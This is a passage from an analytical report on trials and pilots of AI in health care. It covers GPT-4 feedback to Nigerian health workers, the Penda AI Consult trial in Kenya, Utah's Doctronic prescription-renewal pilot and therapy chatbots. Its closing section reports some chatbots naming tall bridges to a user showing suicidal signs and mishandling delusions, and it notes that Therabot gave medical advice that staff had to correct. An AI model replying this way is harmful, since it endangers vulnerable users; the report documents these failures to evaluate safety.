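2. GPT-4 commented on the draft, and the worker revised it.
3. A physician examined the patient independently and provided the actual treatment.
4. Research staff offered laboratory tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia to patients with relevant symptoms.
5. The physician rated both versions of the worker's plan without being told which one followed the AI's advice.

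Each patient had one plan from before the AI's advice and one from after it, so differences between patients could not distort the comparison. The ratings cover about 450 patients because a software error had shown physicians the earlier plans in a fixed order.

In response to the AI's advice, the health workers changed prescriptions for 54% of patients, diagnoses for 41% and tests for 33%. In 95% of cases, they said the AI had helped them provide better care.

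The physicians saw little improvement. They found something wrong with 64% of the first drafts, and the revisions reduced this by less than one percentage point, which could easily be due to chance. The share of plans that left out a medicine the patient needed fell from about 38% to 36%, but the workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

The laboratory results were no better. After reading the AI's advice, workers ordered 27 more anaemia tests and 15 more urine tests, and only one of each found a problem. They also dropped about 30 malaria tests that would have been negative, which was a saving, and one that would have been positive. In that case GPT-4 had advised the worker to make sure the test was positive before treating, but the worker removed the test and kept the malaria drug. Overall, workers chose the wrong treatment for these three conditions about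 7% of the time, with or without AI.

The study may understate what AI can do elsewhere. It took place outside malaria season, and many of the cases were harder than usual. The workers said they would normally have referred 77% of the patients to a physician. *Can Feedback from a Large Language Model Improve Health Care Quality?* (Sautmann, Abaluck and colleagues, 2025) also notes that the workers were better trained than average and knew nobody would carry out their plans.

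### Why readers of the notes saw a benefit

Abaluck and colleagues also asked academic physicians to read the notes for 59 patients. These reviewers did not know which plans followed AI advice either, but they clearly preferred those plans. They found errors in 63% of the first drafts, and the share fell by 16 percentage points after revision. The on-site physicians saw a drop of only 4 points for the same patients, which could have been chance. These patients were not typical, because the researchers chose cases where the first plan looked especially harmful or the two plans differed greatly in harm. The size of the benefit therefore may not apply to other patients, but the two groups of physicians still differed strikingly in how they judged the same cases.

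Much of the disagreement between the academic reviewers and the on-site physicians seems to come from patients with high blood pressure. GPT-4 led workers to do more about the condition, even though its instructions listed it as a low priority unless there were signs of severe heart disease. The academics gave a lot of credit for this. The on-site physicians may have thought that it did not address the complaint the patient came in with, or that the patient was unlikely to keep up the treatment. The academics, who had more training, may also have better understood the long-term risk. The study cannot show which group was right.

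Notes also have a more general weakness, because they contain only what the worker noticed and wrote down. A reviewer can check whether the diagnosis fits the recorded symptoms, and a language model can help the worker make them fit, but neither can detect a symptom the worker missed. The academic reviewers in Nigeria could also read the physician's notes, so this weakness explains less of the disagreement there. The problem is more serious in the Nairobi study, whose raters had only the clinician's record.

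Blood tests indicated anaemia in 49 patients, but the on-site physicians had ordered a test for only four of them. AI did little to fill this gap. The workers had ordered tests for four of the 49 before receiving the AI's advice and for five afterwards.

### Why the health workers did not filter out bad advice

Developers and regulators often rely on a "human in the loop", someone who checks an AI's output before acting on it. The Nigerian workers had this role, and the researchers trained them to treat the AI's advice as potentially flawed and adopt only what they agreed with.

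GPT-4 suggested an average of 3.8 changes to the worker's plan per patient. Abaluck and colleagues used a later model, GPT-5, to compare these suggestions with the physician's plan. About 53% would have brought the worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The workers followed about a third of the suggestions, and 58% of these brought the plans closer. Choosing at random would have given 53%, so the workers' judgment added very little.

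The likely reason is that judging medical advice takes much of the knowledge the advice is supposed to supply. The workers did better with general advice to patients, such as home care. Of the suggestions they followed in this category, 75% brought the plans closer, compared with 57% of all those GPT-4 made. They did hardly better than chance with laboratory tests. They reported AI errors in only 0.5% of cases, perhaps because reporting one meant extra paperwork.

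The workers' notes caused some of the bad advice. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the physician's description of the patient instead, its suggestions about tests improved. But it still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plans further apart.

Even perfect filtering of GPT-4's suggestions would not have fixed most of the problems. In a preliminary analysis, Sautmann and colleagues found that GPT-4 made a relevant suggestion about fewer than 10% of the differences between the workers' plans and the physicians', and that workers acted on it in only 3% of cases.

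### Did patients in Nairobi get better?

The trials of task-shifting to nurses measured deaths and control of the virus. Penda's second study, this time a randomized trial, also measured patients' health. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues), published in the summer of 2026, reports the results. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult, which still used GPT-4o, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment counted as a failure if, within 14 days, a patient came back with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death.

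Before adjustment, treatment failed slightly more often in the AI group (102 patients, or 2.2%) than in the other group (94 patients, or 2.0%). But patients were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and only 401 in the other. After adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians, the researchers estimated that the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a plausible range from 45% lower to 8% higher. NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes this as a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant.

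The results are consistent with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible. The researchers had planned a trial big enough to detect a halving of the failure rate. Bilal Mateen, one of them, told NPR that it would take about 139,000 patients to detect a meaningful difference.

AI Consult again improved the records. A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 of them and gave better ratings to the diagnoses and treatment plans of clinicians who had the tool. But the tool made no clear difference to whether patients with a fever got the right antibiotics, or to the diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and child malnutrition.

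Better decisions may not show up as better health, partly because many primary care patients recover whatever the clinician does. Alastair Denniston, another of the researchers, makes this point in University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*. Penda's care was also unusually good already. According to Korom and colleagues, an earlier system of automatic reminders, together with other efforts, had raised its compliance with guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A weaker clinic might gain more from AI, but many such clinics keep no electronic records for it to check.

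A large benefit to a few people can also have no visible effect on the trial's two-week average. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR about a four-month-old boy who seemed to have a cold. A yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a murmur and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a congenital heart defect. "That's something I would have missed on any other day," she said.

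Clinicians at Penda often didn't follow advice that the panel, judging from the records, considered good. The panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged 92% of them safe and appropriate, or mostly so, and 4% unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Clinicians followed the advice fully in only 195 cases. The panel judged 716 of the clinicians' decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified, and in at least 521 of these the clinician disregarded some or all of it. Requiring clinicians to follow every alert would prevent some of these mistakes, but it would also make them follow the unsafe ones.

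The trial found no sign that AI Consult was dangerous. The panel linked none of the 33 serious events, including six deaths, to the tool, but a study of this size could still miss a rare harm. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit, so ethics committees and an independent safety board oversaw the trial.

AI Consult was also cheap to run. The model cost about four cents per patient, and spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents per patient. These figures exclude the cost of building the software and persuading clinicians to use it.

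### What stronger models could change

GPT-4, GPT-4o and Gemini-2 are now well behind the best models. Agweyu and colleagues call their results a benchmark for a particular time rather than a fixed estimate of what AI can do.

A stronger model would probably make fewer of the useless or misguided suggestions that GPT-4 made in Nigeria, which would matter a great deal if workers cannot filter them out. It might also be better at choosing whom to test for anaemia. It could not account for a symptom that nobody recorded, but it could prompt workers, and members of the public like those in Bean and colleagues' study, with more useful questions. Slow responses may limit the gains in a busy clinic. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, having found that slow advice arrived after the clinician had told the patient what would happen next.

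Other results depend less on the model. Clinicians can ignore excellent advice, and most colds get better without it. With a failure rate of only 2%, a trial the size of Penda's could reliably detect the benefit of even a much better tool only if it prevented about half of all failures.

Every patient in the Kenyan and Nigerian studies saw a clinician, so the studies measure what AI adds to a clinician's care, not *v*, its value to someone who would otherwise have no help. Jonathan Chen, a Stanford physician who was not involved in the Kenyan trial, told NPR that AI may have its biggest impact on access to care. He suggested that AI could draft notes so that clinicians have time for more patients, or deal with patients directly. Njeri's team may see five or six patients an hour, so time for one more an hour would increase that by nearly a fifth. But the median consultation took 11 minutes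 with or without AI Consult, so the tool did not free up any time.

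## What happened when Utah let AI renew prescriptions?

Utah is already testing Chen's idea that AI could deal with patients directly. In January 2026 the state announced an agreement to let Doctronic's AI renew prescriptions. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) describes this as the first state-approved programme of its kind in the country. In the results published so far, a doctor reviewed every renewal. These results give some idea of how often doctors agree with the AI, but very little evidence on whether patients are healthier or find it easier to get care.

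### The bargain between Utah and Doctronic

Utah's legislature created the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy in 2024 to run the state's regulatory sandbox, which is open to companies from any industry. The office signs a "regulatory mitigation agreement" with each company. The office's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) contains Doctronic's terms. The parties signed it in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title.

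The state's licensing division promises not to act against Doctronic for unlicensed practice when its AI renews a prescription. It makes the same promise to the doctors whose names appear on the renewals, as long as they have not dealt with the patient themselves. In return, Doctronic must follow its safety plan and report to the office every month. The agreement lasts a year and can be extended once, by up to another year, and either side can end it at any time for any reason. Patients keep their right to sue, unlike under the Right to Try Act, which largely took it away. Federal law still applies, but the FDA has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

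The agreement lists 192 drugs. Most are common long-term treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression, and some are as mild as vitamin E. But the list also includes blood thinners and flecainide, a drug for abnormal heart rhythms. It leaves out controlled substances, injectable drugs and short courses of antibiotics. The AI cannot start a new treatment or change a dose, and after a limited number of renewals the patient has to see a clinician in person or by video.

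A renewal costs $4, according to Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, and works as follows:

1. The patient proves their identity and uploads a photograph of the pill bottle or an old label.
2. The system looks up the patient's latest prescription in Surescripts, an electronic network that holds prescription records. If the dose or schedule has changed, the case goes to a doctor.
3. The AI asks whether the drug is working, and about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and any blood tests that are due.
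4. It recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor because something is complicated or contradictory.
5. The pharmacist receives a prescription marked as coming from an AI and can refer it back to a Doctronic doctor.

The patient can also ask for a doctor at any point.

Doctors' involvement is supposed to shrink in three phases. For the first 250 patients, a doctor licensed in Utah reviews each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. For the next 1,000 patients, a doctor reviews each renewal afterwards. From then on, doctors check 5% to 10% of renewals each month. Fortune (2026) and Dinsmore describe the first phase as 250 renewals for each type of drug, which would be a much tougher test, but under the agreement it covers 250 patients in total. That averages little more than one patient for each of the 192 drugs. Even if none of the 250 came to serious harm,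 the true rate of serious harm could still be as high as about 1 in 80.

The agreement specifies what Doctronic must measure in each phase, including how often doctors agree with the AI, but it sets no minimum score. Officials decide whether the results are good enough to move to the next phase.

### What the first five months showed

In May 2026, the state published results from the first five months. The AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a doctor. A reviewing doctor agreed with 91% of the recommended renewals and wanted more information, such as a laboratory result, for the other 9%. A second doctor then looked at the disputed cases. At least one doctor thought renewal was appropriate in 97% of the cases where the AI recommended it, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*.

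Out of every 100 requests, the AI recommended renewing about 72 and passed the other 28 to a doctor. Of the 72, the first doctor accepted 65 or 66, the second accepted four or five more, and neither accepted the remaining two. The doctors thought that about nine of the 28 had not needed to be passed on.

Doctronic's own physicians did the rating. Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small, and neither its report nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases. The pilot was still in a phase meant for 250 patients, so the results probably come from fewer than 250 people, although some of them renewed several drugs.

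The 91% is more informative than the 97%. A second doctor reviewed only the cases in which the first had doubts, so the second review could only raise the AI's score. If second doctors had also reviewed the renewals that the first ones accepted, they would probably have objected to some. The office later told the medical board, in slides titled *State of Utah's Healthcare AI*, that doctors agree with the AI as often as they agree with each other. That is a fair standard, since doctors often differ over borderline cases. But two doctors can agree and both be wrong, particularly if they are reading the same incomplete notes.

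The doctors judged whether renewal was appropriate using only the information the AI had gathered, much as the raters in Nairobi had only the clinician's notes. If a patient forgets to mention a fainting spell and the AI doesn't ask, a doctor reading the conversation afterwards is unlikely to object to the renewal.

The AI's caution is reassuring for now. The office called overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system and said it was in no hurry to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, one of Doctronic's founders, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. But the 91% score came from the more cautious version. A version that approves more borderline cases might well score lower, and officials would need new results to find out.

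About three months into the pilot, neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Doctronic rated the risk no higher than "minor-to-moderate" in any case where its AI and a doctor disagreed. Outside testers who deliberately tried to misuse the system found possible weaknesses, but the office thought the safeguards made harm to ordinary users unlikely.

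The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits, because it planned to measure most of them in later phases. It had heard anecdotes about convenience, such as help in several languages and at any hour. Matt Pavelle, Doctronic's other founder, attributes about 30% of the harm from missed medicines to difficulty getting a prescription. But his examples include people who cannot afford the drug, and easier renewal would not help them.

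The pilot also cannot yet show whether AI relieves a shortage of doctors, because a doctor still has to look at every case. Patients in the pilot don't have to show that they lack a doctor, whereas patients seeking expanded access have to show that no satisfactory treatment exists. All of the pilot's patients have had a prescriber at some point, since the AI only renews what somebody else prescribed. Some may now be unable to get an appointment, while others may prefer paying $4 to calling a clinic. The office's figures do not separate these two groups, so they cannot be used to estimate *s*, the share of users who would otherwise have had nothing.

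### Does the AI need a patient's full health record?

Critics of the pilot objected that the AI works without the patient's full medical record. On 6 May the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy responded with a memorandum comparing the AI's information with that of pharmacists, telehealth firms and emergency doctors. Surescripts pharmacy records show which drugs a patient has received. A full medical record would also contain blood tests, blood pressure readings, new diagnoses and notes from a recent hospital stay. A patient whose kidneys are failing may still collect metformin, a diabetes drug, every month, and the pharmacy record would look normal.

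The office considered three options:

- **Option A** would allow a renewal only if Doctronic could retrieve the patient's record, or if the patient accepted a free video appointment with one of its clinicians, after which the company would keep its own record.
- **Option B** would make Doctronic recommend one of these on the patient's first or second visit. A patient could refuse and still get the renewal, but the company would have to record the reason.
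- **Option C** would leave the pilot as it was.

It chose B and gave three reasons. The first, and weakest, was that A would add little safety because the list of drugs already left out those for which a full record matters most. The memorandum says the list excludes drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring, but the list includes metformin and statins, which the memorandum cites as examples of drugs for which test results matter. The memorandum also requires blood tests for several other listed drugs.

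The second reason was that many existing renewals are based on no better information. Most states let pharmacists refill some prescriptions from dispensing records alone, and in busy clinics a covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at each. But a pharmacist's emergency refill is meant to last only until the patient can reach the prescriber, whereas Doctronic can renew a drug for up to 90 days and then renew it again. The office admitted that its comparison with emergency care and pharmacies was "not a complete defense of the Doctronic model". It also acknowledged that missing information matters most in treating chronic disease, which is what Doctronic's patients need.

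Finally, the office thought the lessons from the pilot would probably outweigh the remaining risk. Under Option B, the office would certainly learn why patients refuse to share their records, but it would not learn whether refusing harmed them unless it also followed their health and compared them with similar patients whose records the AI had seen.

The office's main worry about option A was access. By one estimate it cites, 22.1% of adults in Utah have no primary care provider, and many of them would have no record to retrieve. But option A would also let them take a free video appointment, so it would mostly exclude people who refused both record retrieval and the appointment, or who could not manage a video call. Doctronic would pay for the appointments, but they would take doctors' time, which is already in short supply.

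Option B is easier to defend while a doctor reviews every renewal, and the office recommended it partly because of that review. But in the third phase, if a patient had refused both offers, the AI could renew the prescription without having the patient's record and without a doctor reviewing the renewal.

### Who pays when the AI is wrong?

The agreement preserved patients' right to sue, but Doctronic tried to take much of it away in its terms of service. There, the company said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and that using the service did not create a doctor–patient relationship. It also limited any claim to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater, which at $4 a renewal would almost always be $200.

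In the May memorandum, the office proposed deleting the malpractice clause. For prescription renewals, it also wanted to remove the denial of a doctor–patient relationship and lift the limit on damages. It reasoned that Doctronic was in effect exercising clinical judgment, which exposes a doctor to malpractice claims. Doctronic says it has malpractice insurance that covers the AI, but such insurance pays only when the company is liable. The office later listed changes to the terms "to clarify liability" among the improvements to the pilot in its slides.

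Michelle Mello, a professor of health policy and law at Stanford, examined the pilot in *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). According to TechTarget, she found the contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injured a patient.

### Tighter rules for riskier drugs

Members of Utah's medical and pharmacy boards had publicly questioned several drugs on the list. They were worried about heart rhythm drugs, about bleeding in patients on blood thinners, and about steroids and diuretics when the AI could not see a complete record. The office accepted much of this and proposed new rules:

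| Drugs | Proposed rule |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar heart rhythm drugs | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which prevent clots | Ask about bleeding, new medicines and planned procedures before each refill, and send any "yes" to a doctor; first supply limited to 30 days; up-to-date blood tests; a doctor's visit at about 90 days and a review twice a year after that |
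| Steroids such as prednisone | No AI renewal of short courses; for long-term use, a doctor's visit at 60 days and every three months after that |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | A blood test within 30 days of the first refill and a doctor's visit at 90 days |

These rules resemble the written protocol that South African nurses followed in STRETCH, which listed what to check and when to call a doctor. They should make the service safer, but they also make it less useful to a patient who cannot find a doctor, because someone on a blood thinner would need to see one within about three months. Doctronic's proposal offered video visits for $39, which may solve that problem for some patients. One drug, probably flecainide, has come off the list, according to the slides, which do not name it.

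### The medical board's objections

Eleven of the medical board's 14 members signed a letter on 20 April 2026 asking the state to suspend the whole programme immediately. The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) complained that it had learned of the agreement only after the system was live. It also argued that every refill requires a new clinical decision, and that patients who keep refilling without one may stay on an outdated or poorly chosen treatment for months or years.

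The state refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), officials replied that a doctor was reviewing every renewal, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the office could change or cancel the pilot. They also reminded the board that its role was advisory and suggested that it had sidestepped the open meetings law by writing the letter outside an open meeting.

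The reply was convincing about the first phase, but the board objected mainly to AI renewing prescriptions without a doctor, which the later phases are meant to allow. The complaint about consultation was also fair, because Doctronic's own proposal, which is part of the agreement, had said that the medical board would be able to learn from the pilot and would receive its results.

The American College of Physicians (2026), which represents 163,000 doctors and medical students, urged the board in June to oppose any move to autonomous renewal without independent evidence of safety. It pointed out that a high rate of agreement between the AI and doctors does not show whether the AI misses important problems or wrongly refuses people the drugs they need. It also warned of "automation bias", the tendency to trust a computer's recommendation too readily. This could also affect the pilot's results,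 because a doctor who reads the AI's recommendation before deciding is more likely to agree with it.

The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) objected that designs like this one make human review occasional instead of continuous. The pilot does this on purpose, because a service that always needs a doctor can do little about a shortage of doctors. The disagreement is about how much evidence the state should have before each reduction in review, which the Doctronic agreement did not settle.

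### A stricter agreement and a wider experiment

Utah set clearer standards in a later agreement with Legion Health, whose AI renews only psychiatric drugs that patients already take, such as common antidepressants. The Utah Department of Commerce says the AI cannot renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or any controlled substance. It must refer a patient to a human clinician at any sign of suicidal thoughts, mania, pregnancy or severe side effects.

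Legion must also meet fixed targets. A doctor reviews the first 250 requests in advance and must agree with the AI on more than 98% of them, which allows at most four disagreements. The next 1,000 are reviewed afterwards, and agreement must exceed 99%, which allows at most nine. Doctronic's 91% and 97% would both miss the first target, although the two companies may not count disagreements in the same way. A fixed target stops officials from lowering the standard after they see the results. But it also gives a company a reason to prefer reviewers who tend to agree with the AI, so it matters who employs them.

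The state has started to bring in outsiders. It has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the office has formed a working group with the medical board. In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported that the five-member board overseeing the pilot was made up of AI specialists, none of them doctors. The office now also has an advisory group that includes several clinicians and Mello. The office has asked the medical board to help assess about 40 proposals for new pilots.

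Doctronic told Perrone that it expected to move to fully automated renewals soon, but the agreement requires it to first complete the phase in which doctors review each renewal afterwards. It also hopes to add injectable drugs, including those for diabetes and weight loss, once the system has proved safe. Mello had warned of such "scope creep", in which a company makes large changes to a tool after approval and faces less scrutiny than it did at the start.

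In October, Utah approved three more pilots, covering acne treatment, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy, according to ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026). The acne service, from Nolla Health, can issue a first prescription, which Doctronic's AI may not do. Issuing a first prescription is harder than renewing one because no doctor has already diagnosed the patient. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* that the service starts at $4.99 a month and, like Doctronic's, has three stages of physician review.

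Utah is also drafting a permanent law. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the text that the office and a state legislator, Dave Shallenberger, published on 24 November for the 2027 session. The draft recognises three kinds of clinical AI, depending on how early a clinician gets involved. An "assistive" system needs a licensed provider's approval before anything clinical happens, as in Doctronic's first phase. A "directive" system acts first, under an approved written protocol, and a provider reviews the action later, as in Doctronic's second phase. An "integrated autonomous" system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The draft defines meaningful review as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it reaches them. The company would be held responsible as a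 provider and would have no protection from malpractice claims. The office says the text is "not set in stone" and has asked for comments.

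## Do chatbots help people who cannot get a therapist?

Doctronic's AI relies on a doctor's existing diagnosis when it renews a prescription, but a therapy chatbot often talks to someone no clinician has assessed. Researchers can't tell from the conversation how that person would have done without the chatbot, so they compare users with a control group. As with the lay counsellors in Goa, the measured benefit depends on what the control group gets.

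### What a waiting list can show

Many trials put the control group on a waiting list, so its members get the treatment only after the trial ends. These trials test whether a chatbot is better than no treatment. That is the only comparison the scarcity argument requires, and it estimates *v* in the earlier formula. Trials that compare a chatbot with therapists test whether it is as good as proper care.

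The estimate is usually too high. Cuijpers, Miguel and colleagues (2024), in *The overestimation of the effect sizes of psychotherapies for depression*, pooled 333 trials of therapies that involved some human support. On the standardised scale used for the lay counsellors, therapy had an effect of 0.95 compared with a waiting list and 0.63 compared with usual care. People who got therapy improved by similar amounts in both kinds of trial, so the difference came mainly from the control groups, which improved by 0.37 on waiting lists and 0.64 in usual care.

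Some of that is not distortion, because usual care can include real treatment. But being on a trial's waiting list may also be worse than having no therapist. Cuijpers and colleagues mention the idea that people who expect treatment put off changing until it arrives. *Time-Dependent Changes in Depressive Symptoms Among Control Participants* describes an earlier review in which treatments looked more effective when compared with waiting lists than with groups that got no treatment. Someone like Johansson, with no appointment to wait for, may do more to help herself than a participant who knows an app is coming in eight weeks.

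### The Therabot trial

Therabot is a mental health chatbot that uses generative AI. Researchers at Dartmouth College trained it on material based on good psychotherapy practice, particularly cognitive behavioural therapy (CBT), which teaches people to change unhelpful thoughts and habits. It was the first chatbot of its kind to show clinical results in a published trial, according to VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026).

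In *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*, Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau used advertisements on Meta's platforms to recruit 210 American adults with major depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. They randomly assigned 106 to use the chatbot, Therabot, and 104 to a waiting list. Participants in the Therabot group received daily prompts from the app for four weeks and could keep using it for another four. They used it for more than six hours on average.

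Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026) reports average reductions of 51% in symptoms of depression, 31% in anxiety and 19% in concerns related to eating disorders. These percentages overstate Therabot's effect, because people on the waiting list also got better. After eight weeks, depression scores had fallen by 7.9 points among depressed people with Therabot and by 4.2 points among those without it, so just over half of the improvement would probably have happened anyway. Anxiety scores fell by 3.2 points with Therabot and 1.1 without.

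The remaining benefit was large. For depression, it was between 0.8 and 0.9 on the standardised scale, close to the 0.95 that Cuijpers and colleagues found for human-supported therapies tested against waiting lists. The participants and methods differed too much to show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, but the result is encouraging for people who have no therapist.

During the trial, however, clinicians and researchers read Therabot's messages after it sent them and contacted participants when something looked wrong. According to *What 2026 Research Says About AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a blog post from a vendor, staff stepped in 15 times over suicidal thoughts and 13 times to correct medical advice that Therabot should not have given. At that rate, roughly one intervention for every four users, a service with a million users would need more than 260,000 interventions in eight weeks.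 The trial therefore supports a supervised chatbot, but the researchers did not test one that a company might sell without supervision.

In Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025), Jacobson, one of the researchers, says the United States has about 1,600 patients with depression or anxiety for every available provider. He hopes AI can help people outside the mental health system. But his team warns that chatbots without a clinician's oversight could be dangerous to someone in a crisis.

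### Tougher comparisons in 2026

The largest of the new trials tested Kai, a chatbot that works through messaging apps. In *Efficacy of a Conversational AI Agent for Psychiatric Symptoms*, Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues randomly assigned 995 distressed Israeli university students to Kai, face-to-face group therapy or a waiting list for 12 weeks. Kai's users ended with anxiety scores about two points lower than those of either other group, on a scale that runs to 21. Their depression scores were also two points lower than those of students on the waiting list. Symptoms of post-traumatic stress did not differ.

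Group therapy did not reduce anxiety in this trial, which makes Kai's advantage over it less impressive. A second paper, *Attachment, loneliness, and social support as moderators of conversational AI–based mental health* (Shoshani, Gurfinkel and colleagues, 2026), gives average scores for 977 students in what appears to be the same trial. Anxiety fell from 7.2 to 6.3 among Kai's users and rose from about 7.5 to 8.7 in both other groups, so more than half of Kai's advantage came from the other groups getting worse. Shoshani, who is also chief psychologist at the company behind Kai, told HCPLive (*Conversational AI for Anxiety Matches Group Therapy Outcomes, With Anat Shoshani, PhD*) that the trial took place during prolonged stress in Israel, when a weekly group may not have been enough.

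The advantage lasted for at least three months, although only 64% of the students completed the final survey. By contrast, an earlier review cited in *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) found that chatbots had no substantial effect on depression or anxiety after three months. Licensed clinicians also reviewed messages that Kai's software flagged as signs of acute distress.

The British company Limbic compared its own chatbot, Limbic Care, with a digital workbook. *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI* (McFadyen, Habicht et al., 2026) describes the study, which recruited 540 American adults who had symptoms of anxiety or depression and were not in therapy. Some got the chatbot, which leads users through CBT exercises, and the others got the workbook, which had the same exercises as text and pictures. Over six weeks, people opened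 the app 2.4 times as often as the workbook and spent 3.8 times as long on it, but their anxiety and depression improved no more than those of the workbook group.

This result suggests that the time people spend with a chatbot is a poor measure of how much it helps them. It does not show that the app is useless, because both groups improved and the trial had no untreated group to show how much of that was due to the exercises. Users who chose the app's guided sessions had a larger fall in anxiety, though people who choose to do more may also be more determined to get better.

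*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared ChatMind, an app built for short, goal-focused therapy, with ChatGPT, a general-purpose chatbot of the kind many people would use without such an app. The study assigned 147 adults to ChatMind, ChatGPT or no intervention. After three weeks, one measure of depression had improved by 0.47 with ChatMind and 0.44 with ChatGPT, relative to no intervention. Neither showed a clear benefit on a second measure of depression or on the measures of anxiety and well-being, and ChatMind did not clearly outperform ChatGPT on any measure.

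The trial had so few people that it could easily have missed a real difference. Only 39% of the ChatMind group completed all their sessions, compared with 62% of the ChatGPT group. Everyone in the control group knew they would get ChatMind later, so that group was close to a waiting list. Still, developers who claim that a specialised app is better than ChatGPT need evidence, which this trial does not provide.

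Yesil (2026), *AI Chatbots Fail to Lower Maternal Mental Distress*, reports a trial that gave 400 pregnant women and new parents from ethnic minorities either a maternal health chatbot or a monthly children's book. After a year, anxiety and depression were almost the same in both groups, and the results rule out all but a small benefit. The chatbot appears to be Rosie, which the University of Maryland's *Pocket Sized Support for New Parents* describes as a source of health information on matters such as breastfeeding and medication doses. Participants did not have to be distressed to join. The trial is therefore weak evidence about therapy chatbots, but it is a good reason not to assume that access to any friendly health chatbot improves mental health.

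### What the trials add up to

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots as Therapeutic Tools*, combined 14 randomized trials with 6,314 participants and found a small average benefit of 0.30. That average could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to 0.59. The effect in a new setting could be anything from considerable harm to a very large benefit, partly because the trials have little in common. One concerned students' anxiety in an English course, and another gave information to older patients before knee surgery.

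Reviews that focus on depression give somewhat higher averages. *Therapeutic Interaction Features of AI Chatbots in Depression Interventions* reports an effect of 0.46 across 11 trials, but the range includes no effect. Yuan, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression*, found a benefit of 0.40 for depression and none for anxiety. In the Kai trial, by contrast, anxiety improved most.

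None of the four 2026 trials compared a chatbot with individual therapy. Kai's developers have planned one that would, according to ISRCTN's *Testing an AI emotional support companion for university students' psychological wellbeing*. For now, most comparisons with individual therapists rely on experts' ratings of transcripts. The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* (2025) describes a study in which 75 mental health professionals and trainees rated one transcript from a human therapist and one from ChatGPT, and preferred the human's. Limbic's *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* reports a contrasting result from a larger study, in which 227 people had a live session with a human CBT therapist, a general language model, or the same model with Limbic's clinical software added. Clinicians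 who did not know which was which rated the model with Limbic's software at least as highly as the best human therapy.

Limbic stands to benefit from this result, but the study design was much stronger than a comparison of two transcripts. Raters can judge only how well a session follows the rules of good CBT, so their ratings don't measure whether the client gets better.

### Unsafe replies to people in crisis

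Almost all the evidence of benefit comes from purpose-built tools, but far more people use general-purpose and companion chatbots, where most of the evidence of harm comes from. *Therapeutic Chatbot Shows Promise in Randomized Clinical Trial* (Psychiatric News, 2025) quotes Heinz and colleagues as saying that companion chatbots can be very engaging but "are not trained or evaluated for treating clinical-level mental health symptoms".

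In 2025 a team led by Jared Moore at Stanford tested how language models and therapy chatbots replied to signs of suicidal thinking, delusion and other serious symptoms. In one test, a user who had just lost a job asked about tall bridges in New York. Some chatbots expressed sympathy and then named bridges. The chatbots also often failed to respond sensibly when a user claimed to be dead, a known delusion. Human therapists given the same messages did better. Some of the failures came from products sold for therapy, so a chatbot built for therapy is not necessarily safe.

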